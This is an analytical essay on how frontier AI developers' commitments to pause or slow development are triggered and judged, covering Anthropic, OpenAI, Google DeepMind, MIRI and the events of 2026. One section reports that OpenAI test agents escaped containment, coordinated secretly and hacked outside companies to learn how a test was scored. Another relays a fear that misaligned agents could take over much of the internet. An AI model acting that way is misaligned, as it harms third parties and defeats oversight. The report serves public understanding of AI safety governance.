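Under version 3.4, outsiders can examine more than they could under earlier versions. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers highly capable models and omits information readers need to judge its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish a response. The trust must approve reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers can criticise a decision but cannot block it.

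Some thresholds can be difficult for outsiders to check, such as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically accelerating AI progress. For the second condition, progress must be at least twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without such help. AI must also plausibly account for much of the increase, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

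Anthropic illustrates a doubling of the rate of progress by starting with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these changes have the effect of 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. At double the rate, one year brings two years of progress, which has the effect of 9 × 9 = 81 times as much. Doubling each researcher's productivity is not enough, because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

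In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which used private data to assess Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's illustration, that would be a 76-fold gain instead of 81-fold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

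With so small a margin, much depends on the evidence, and the public could see little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic let METR disclose this and publish its main conclusions about risk. That is far better than no review, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement rather than check it themselves.

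On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, based on METR's published report, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra worked at METR but had not seen the private material. Four days later, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus, quoted by Zinner, that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

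Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the prospectus, Anthropic did not identify the future models or state how much acceleration it expected from them. Outsiders could therefore learn that Anthropic considered the condition met, but they could not check why. It was also unclear whether any promise to delay now applied, because that depends on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

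Meeting the threshold also triggers measures that don't depend on competitors, including ambitious security research, detailed records of AI development inside the company and systematic tests of its models' alignment. These precautions are useful, but Anthropic can take all of them while training more capable models. Its stricter recommendations are for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following them alone.

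### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

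The clause was meant to prevent a race in which nobody had time for safety. A company that kept this promise would give up the chance to build AGI first, which is at least as drastic as MIRI's change of strategy. But the trigger is a rival's progress, not the difficulty of alignment. If every leading project were careless, OpenAI would not have to stop competing with any of them. If a careful rival were about to build AGI without knowing how to align it, the clause would require OpenAI to help, whereas MIRI would want both to stop.

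OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the rival shared its values and took safety seriously enough, and how close the rival was to success. Competitors seldom judge each other favourably on these points, especially when doing so would mean losing the race.

A close race makes the condition harder to meet. If three equally advanced companies together have a 90% chance of building AGI within two years, each has a 30% chance of building it first. If "success" means being first, none of them has a better-than-even chance, even though AGI is very likely to arrive. The promise would work best when one careful project was far ahead, which is also when a dangerous race is least likely.

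The public would probably notice if OpenAI began to assist a rival, but would find it much harder to tell if OpenAI should have done so and had not, because OpenAI's estimates of a competitor's chances are private.

### The frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is closer to Anthropic's policy. Its second version, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI set two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level.

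A model reaches the Critical level for AI self-improvement if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains this for several months. This condition is much more definite than Amodei's change of belief. However, the halt would end once OpenAI had written a suitable standard and met it, and OpenAI itself would judge whether the standard was suitable.

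An internal group of experts advises OpenAI's leaders on whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. Outsiders can read the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models, but they depend on the company to disclose what it finds in models it has not released.

OpenAI also reserved the right to loosen its safeguards if another developer released a system with High or Critical abilities and no comparable protection. It would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, judge that loosening them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

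OpenAI's clause can be abused in the same way as Anthropic's, but the burden of proof is different. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it has good evidence that a rival lacks them, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. OpenAI's wording is therefore safer when nobody knows what competitors are doing. But it could still let safeguards weaken over a long period if several companies each stayed slightly more careful than the worst of the others.

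Google DeepMind organises its Frontier Safety Framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without additional protection. In the first version, published in May 2024, the company said that if a model came too close to one of these levels before the protection was ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take further steps such as more precise testing. The company could therefore keep this promise by doing more testing, without pausing.

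The February 2025 version required a suitable internal governance body to approve a written safety argument before the general release of a model that had reached a critical level for misuse. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended such reviews to some large-scale uses inside the company, where a model that speeds up AI research could be dangerous without being released to the public. It also said it aimed to tell governments if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This resembles Anthropic's promise to sound the alarm, but it applies to one dangerous model, not to a general failure of alignment research.

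Google DeepMind's competitor clause was very broad. In February 2025 the company described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and wrote that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to announce a change or to remain more careful than its rivals.

### The promises beside MIRI's decision

| Source | Trigger | Who judges | Action | How an outsider could tell |
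|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 essay | Alignment proves unsolvable, or nearly so | Not stated | Gather evidence and sound the alarm | A public warning would be visible, but not the failure to give one |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2025 | Safeguards fall behind abilities | Anthropic | Pause training or deployment | Published assessments |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Automated AI research, combined with a clear lead or careful rivals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Delay development and deployment as needed | Risk reports and outside review, with much evidence withheld |
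| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI | OpenAI | Stop competing and assist | Assistance would be visible, but OpenAI's estimates would not |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | A Critical ability without a suitable safety standard | OpenAI's leaders, with board oversight | Halt further development | Safety reports, mostly on released models |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | A critical capability level | Internal governance bodies | Hold back release until they approve the safety argument | Published reports, and possibly a warning to governments |
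| MIRI, 2023 | None published in advance | MIRI's leaders | Put policy and communications ahead of research | A public announcement, then changes in staff and spending |

MIRI changed course without having promised to. The frontier developers described in advance the conditions under which they would change course, but kept the power to decide when those conditions were met. Since they have far more revenue to lose than MIRI had, a promise would be most useful if it made bad news harder for them to ignore. For that, someone else would need to have a say in whether the conditions had been met.

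MIRI was no more open about its evidence than frontier developers were about theirs. Anthropic has shown METR far more about its own progress than MIRI has published about the alignment research programme it abandoned.

A trigger set in advance might also have helped MIRI. If it had decided in 2017 to end the programme unless important results came within two years, it might have stopped a year earlier, though it might equally have abandoned good research too soon.

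### Two readings of vague conditions

On a sympathetic reading, nobody can specify in advance which evidence should stop AI development. Anthropic's changes to its thresholds support this reading. In 2023 it treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself as grounds for stronger safeguards, but a year later it decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify them. It revised its definition of automated AI research in April and July 2026, and admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". A company bound to its first definition might have stopped for the wrong reason or missed the real danger.

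Vague policies can also be useful without being binding. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, had promoted such policies before joining the company. He argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a safeguard companies widely practise or support can influence regulation even if nobody has made an ironclad commitment to it. Governments that later wanted to act could use existing practice as a minimum. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement of the rewrite that it was reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable.

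A critical reading is that vague conditions ensure that the moment to act never clearly arrives. The timing of the rewrite gives this some support. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that it was increasingly hard to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research. Its rules at the time would then have required it to make a case that it had dealt with the most pressing misalignment risks. Two weeks later it replaced those rules and dropped the general commitment to pause, just as that commitment was becoming more likely to matter. The timing does not prove a motive, since a complete rewrite takes longer than two weeks and Anthropic had published a risk report of the relevant kind anyway.

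People had also relied on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. A promise gives outsiders little protection if the company can withdraw it before it becomes hard to keep, even when everyone who wrote it was sincere.

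The sympathetic reading is convincing about evidence but much less convincing about who should judge it. A company may not know what a world where alignment is hard would look like, but it can still say who will decide whether it is in one, and how often. Anthropic could ask its outside reviewers to estimate the chance of its pessimistic scenario for each risk report, and publish their estimate. Readers would then see a rise from, say, 10% to 30%, even if nobody had foreseen the evidence that caused it.

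## What frontier developers had done by December 2026

By early December 2026, no frontier developer had declared alignment too hard to solve in time and changed course as a result. Anthropic came closest to meeting a published condition when it said in November that it had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but even that did not clearly oblige it to delay anything. Two companies did slow down during the year. OpenAI paused training after its own AI agents attacked other companies, and Anthropic postponed its next model and held back others.

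### From the July attack to the September call

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that agents it was testing, AI systems that work through many-step tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked environment and reached the open internet. The agents had hacked into at least two companies, Modal Labs and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to try to score higher on a test of hacking skill, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

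The attack hurt nobody and caused little economic damage. Like OpenAI's boat-racing experiment, it supports both MIRI's premise about unintended goals and Christiano's view that researchers can learn from early failures.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He did not cite a Critical ability, so OpenAI seems to have reacted to an emergency its Preparedness Framework had not described.

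A week later, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next. OpenAI backed the letter as a company, saying in a statement that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

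The request is close to MIRI's off switch, and it committed none of the companies to anything.

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He was worried about unsafe development practices and thought people were underestimating what AI could do, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time important people still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

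Hubinger's reply was a kind of alarm, but it differed from the one Anthropic had promised for its pessimistic scenario. It came from one employee, who said there was no plan yet, not that no plan could work.

A few days after the resignation, Amodei called for a slowdown across the industry and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

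Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

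Amodei asked for much less than MIRI did. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much from the models of the time. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models were so informative that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

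### What Anthropic did in November

Amodei published the second part of his essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it he described several things Anthropic had done, or was about to do, on its own.

| Measure | What it involves | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to pretraining | Anthropic postpones pretraining of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks | When Anthropic is satisfied with its security and alignment work |
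| Pause in general release | Anthropic does not release new frontier models generally | When its misuse classifiers are good enough |
| Waiting period | Anthropic does not use a new model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable | 14 days after training, for each such model |

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Misuse classifiers are filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm, such as planning a cyberattack. Some news reports treated the first two measures as one. For example, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but the six weeks apply to training, and the pause in releases has no fixed length.

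Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

The training delay looks very much like the kind of pause Anthropic had promised before it withdrew that commitment in February, nine months earlier. Amodei explained that Anthropic waited because it had decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation in full.

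Anthropic's current policy probably did not require the delay. It requires one only if there is good evidence of a clear lead or of careful rivals. Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", and after the attack on Hugging Face it would have been hard to find strong evidence that every rival was careful. He presented the delay as voluntary and said that no incident had caused it.

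The pause in releases also resembles the old rule, which covered deployment as well as training. But it was triggered by a weakness in Anthropic's defences against misuse of its models, so the pause is poor evidence of what the company would do if it became pessimistic about alignment.

Anthropic had not promised a waiting period in any of its earlier documents. The new waiting period goes further than the precautions Anthropic had tied to its threshold for automated research, because it restricts the research itself. Amodei called it an experiment. It is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require of every developer.

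He continued to oppose a general pause. This is consistent with Anthropic's 2023 essay, since he does not believe the world is in one of the pessimistic scenarios the essay describes.

Anthropic did keep one recent promise. By the end of November, evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were working inside the company, less than three months after Amodei had committed to the idea. Under StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked how anybody could know that the training delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been planning to spend the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another reader thought an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Evaluators with access to the training schedule could answer the question directly if Anthropic let them publish what they found.

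Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block the training and release of models that posed an unacceptable risk. For now, Anthropic itself decides whether a condition for stopping has been met. If Congress agreed to his proposal, someone outside the company would have that power.

### How much time the measures buy

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a close race. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026) added in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group's model probably underestimated the effect slightly.

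The estimate is so low largely because Anthropic did not stop its research. During the six weeks, its staff can keep developing better methods with help from its existing models, then use those methods in the postponed training run, which recovers much of the lost time. Anthropic mainly wanted the delay so that it could protect its model weights (the values a model learns in training) from theft and improve alignment. Six weeks of security work before the next model exists could be valuable even if that model is hardly less advanced when it arrives.

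The waiting period looks less impressive but could have a greater effect. Lifland reported these median estimates:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

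The second milestone is delayed more because each new generation of models adds another wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations would be needed once recursive self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would delay the milestone by at most 12 weeks, because researchers can still use older models during each wait.

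All these figures depend on an uncertain model of how AI research speeds up, and the estimates for the legal wait generously assume that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Even so, all the figures are far below the extra year or two that Amodei had said in September would greatly reduce the risk. Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop. He had taken Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but changed the figure to 85 after reading the second.

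### Why stopping would cost a developer more than it cost MIRI

If Anthropic's leaders came to share MIRI's pessimism, they would have far more to lose than MIRI did by acting on it. The most obvious loss is revenue. Customers pay for the most capable models, and if Anthropic stopped improving its own, many would leave once rivals had something better. Anthropic would then have less money for alignment research. It would also lose some of its influence on governments, which *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long and mostly critical essay, lists as one of the better arguments for staying in the race.

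Investors are another constraint. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That is more than 11,000 times what MIRI spent in 2025. Donors who had funded MIRI's mathematics could be disappointed when it turned to campaigning, but unlike Anthropic's investors, they had not expected a profit.

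Investors did not object to the measures of 30 November. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, Nolan reported. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited Reuters figures showing that the shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before and reached $98.85 in early trading that day. The rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough at Anthropic had also spread over the weekend. It does suggest that a company can withstand a six-week delay. Investors had just bought shares in the expectation of sales that an indefinite stop would threaten.

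Employees can push a company toward caution or toward speed. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies took more interest in the practice when candidates who turned them down gave this as their reason. He calls this effect a "Race to the Top". Coxon's resignation showed that Anthropic could also lose people by moving too fast. When the company's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. But if Anthropic stopped building frontier models, employees who still wanted to build them could join a competitor. MIRI had much less reason to worry about this, since its researchers' departure did not speed up a rival's work on AGI.

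MIRI also had no reason to fear that abandoning its research would let a more dangerous version of it win. A frontier developer may believe that stopping would let a more dangerous competitor win. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic on these grounds. He argued that stopping alone is a bad bet if a good outcome has an 80% chance when Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance when somebody else does.

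Whether it is depends on the chance that stopping would lead to a halt by everyone. Call this chance h. Suppose that Anthropic would win the race half the time if it continued, and that a general halt would lead to a good outcome 90% of the time. With RogerDearnaley's figures, continuing gives:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%

Stopping gives a 90% chance of success if the halt happens and 60% if it doesn't, or 60% + 30% × h overall. Anthropic should then stop only if h is more than a third. If its leaders are about as pessimistic as MIRI's, and put the two chances of success at 5% and 3% instead of 80% and 60%, continuing gives 4% and stopping gives 3% + 87% × h. Stopping is then better once h is slightly above 1%.

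The fear of a careless rival is therefore a strong reason to continue for someone who thinks the careful company will probably succeed, but a very weak one for someone who thinks it will almost certainly fail. The calculation ignores the possibility that Anthropic could help bring about a halt by staying in the race. If it could, only the additional chance of a halt from stopping would count. The calculation also takes the 80% and 60% as given, though a company with billions of dollars at stake has a strong incentive to reach estimates that justify continuing.

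Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more power to raise standards but also speeds up the whole field, and that Anthropic would keep some of that power if it were behind. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them is worth speeding up the race.

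### The dispute over stopping alone

In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, which started a long argument. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is the advice that people who think their company is building something that could kill everyone should stop and warn the public. In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander wrote that his first choice was a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second was a pause among the companies that took alignment most seriously.

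He disagreed with SURA about what to do if both of these failed. Under what he called "plan C", the more careful companies would build very powerful AI with as large a lead as possible, use the lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful companies caught up. On this view, stopping early would waste the lead, because the dangerous systems would still arrive and the people most worried about them would no longer be building them.

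The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objected that this is equivalent to openly trying to dominate everyone else. In both cases, a group that considers itself the good side decides to build dangerous technology quickly so that others do not get it first. Every company can reason this way, as Altman and Amodei each could about the other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argued that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop. He also thought that people who resign loudly clearly have an effect, and the reaction to Coxon supports him, at least on public attention.

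Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). He said that Alexander had mostly argued against a company that stops for good and sends its researchers home. Irving defended a conditional pause, in which a company would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research too. It would move the affected staff to alignment and to improving its products, and resume training if others did not pause in response.

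A company that pauses in this way keeps its staff and at least some of its income. It can also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and adapt the terms for wider use later. Anthropic's delay in November had some of these features, including the transfer of staff. But Anthropic postponed one training run while its research continued, and it did not tie the length of the delay to its rivals' actions.

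### Two companies with a six-month lead between them

A simplified case shows what each kind of stop could achieve. Suppose that, if nothing changes, a careful company will build a dangerously capable AI in 12 months and a careless rival will do so in 18. Assume for now that the careful company's actions do not affect the rival's speed.

| Choice of the careful company | If the rival carries on | If the rival stops too |
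|---|---|---|
| Permanent stop now | The rival builds the first dangerous AI at month 18 | Nobody builds it while both hold back |
| Conditional stop now, for three months | The careful company resumes and can build it at month 15, three months ahead | Nobody builds it while both hold back |
| Late stop at month 12 | The careful company can wait until month 18 before losing its lead | Both wait on the edge of the dangerous level |

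If the careful company stops permanently and its careless rival carries on, the first dangerous AI is delayed by six months, but the rival builds it. The careful company's researchers could spend all 18 months on alignment, and the rival could ignore everything they found.

The conditional stop uses three months of the lead. The careful company can use the other three months later, so it still gets six months of extra safety work in total, as it would from a late stop. The two stops differ in which models its researchers get to study. Alexander's plan is attractive if they learn much more from models close to the dangerous level, or if those models can do useful alignment research.

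Suppose a month of work on such models is worth two months of work on today's. The late stop then buys the equivalent of 12 months. The conditional stop buys 3 months of work now and 3 later, the equivalent of 3 + 6 = 9. In return for the 3 months it gives up, the careful company gets a chance that the rival will stop as well. If both would then stop for two years, and a month of that time is again worth one month, the conditional stop is better when the chance is above 20%:

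24 × p + 9 × (1 − p) > 12, so p > 0.2

If both would stop for ten years, the chance only has to exceed about 3%. The required chance depends heavily on how long a halt the company hopes to start, which is one reason people who want a halt of decades, as MIRI does, are readier to accept an early stop.

In practice the lead may be much shorter than six months. CA23, who believes that Anthropic is already planning a late stop, expected it to have less than a month of lead to use when the time came. With a one-month lead, the late stop would gain the equivalent of two months. A three-month conditional stop would be even worse, because the careful company would end up two months behind if its rival ignored the stop. The company could stop for only two weeks and keep half its lead, but a pause that short might not persuade anyone.

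The rival's speed also depends partly on the leader. Competitors copy successful methods, and they find it easier to raise money when somebody has shown what is possible. If the careful company races for a year, it may bring the dangerous level closer for both and arrive with a smaller lead than it started with. Stopping early would give the rival less to copy.

Another difficulty with a late stop is knowing when month 12 has come, as the uncertainty over Anthropic's threshold for automated research showed. If progress is accelerating, an error of a few weeks could take the company past the point where it meant to stop. It would also face that decision when its models were most valuable and its investors were most eager for it to sell them.

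Conditional pauses also require good judgement. Irving acknowledged that a company would have to use ambiguous evidence about other companies' intentions to decide whether its pause was working, and companies do not usually act on such evidence. A rival might announce a pause in large training runs but quietly continue with smaller experiments. He therefore denied that companies would necessarily agree to a conditional pause more readily than to a simple one.

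Lifland described a version of the conditional stop that governments would support. AI research and development would pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, while negotiators tried hard to agree an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless of what it was offered, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without falling behind. Lifland thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. On that estimate, even a company that used its entire lead to work on alignment would need other countries to slow down too.
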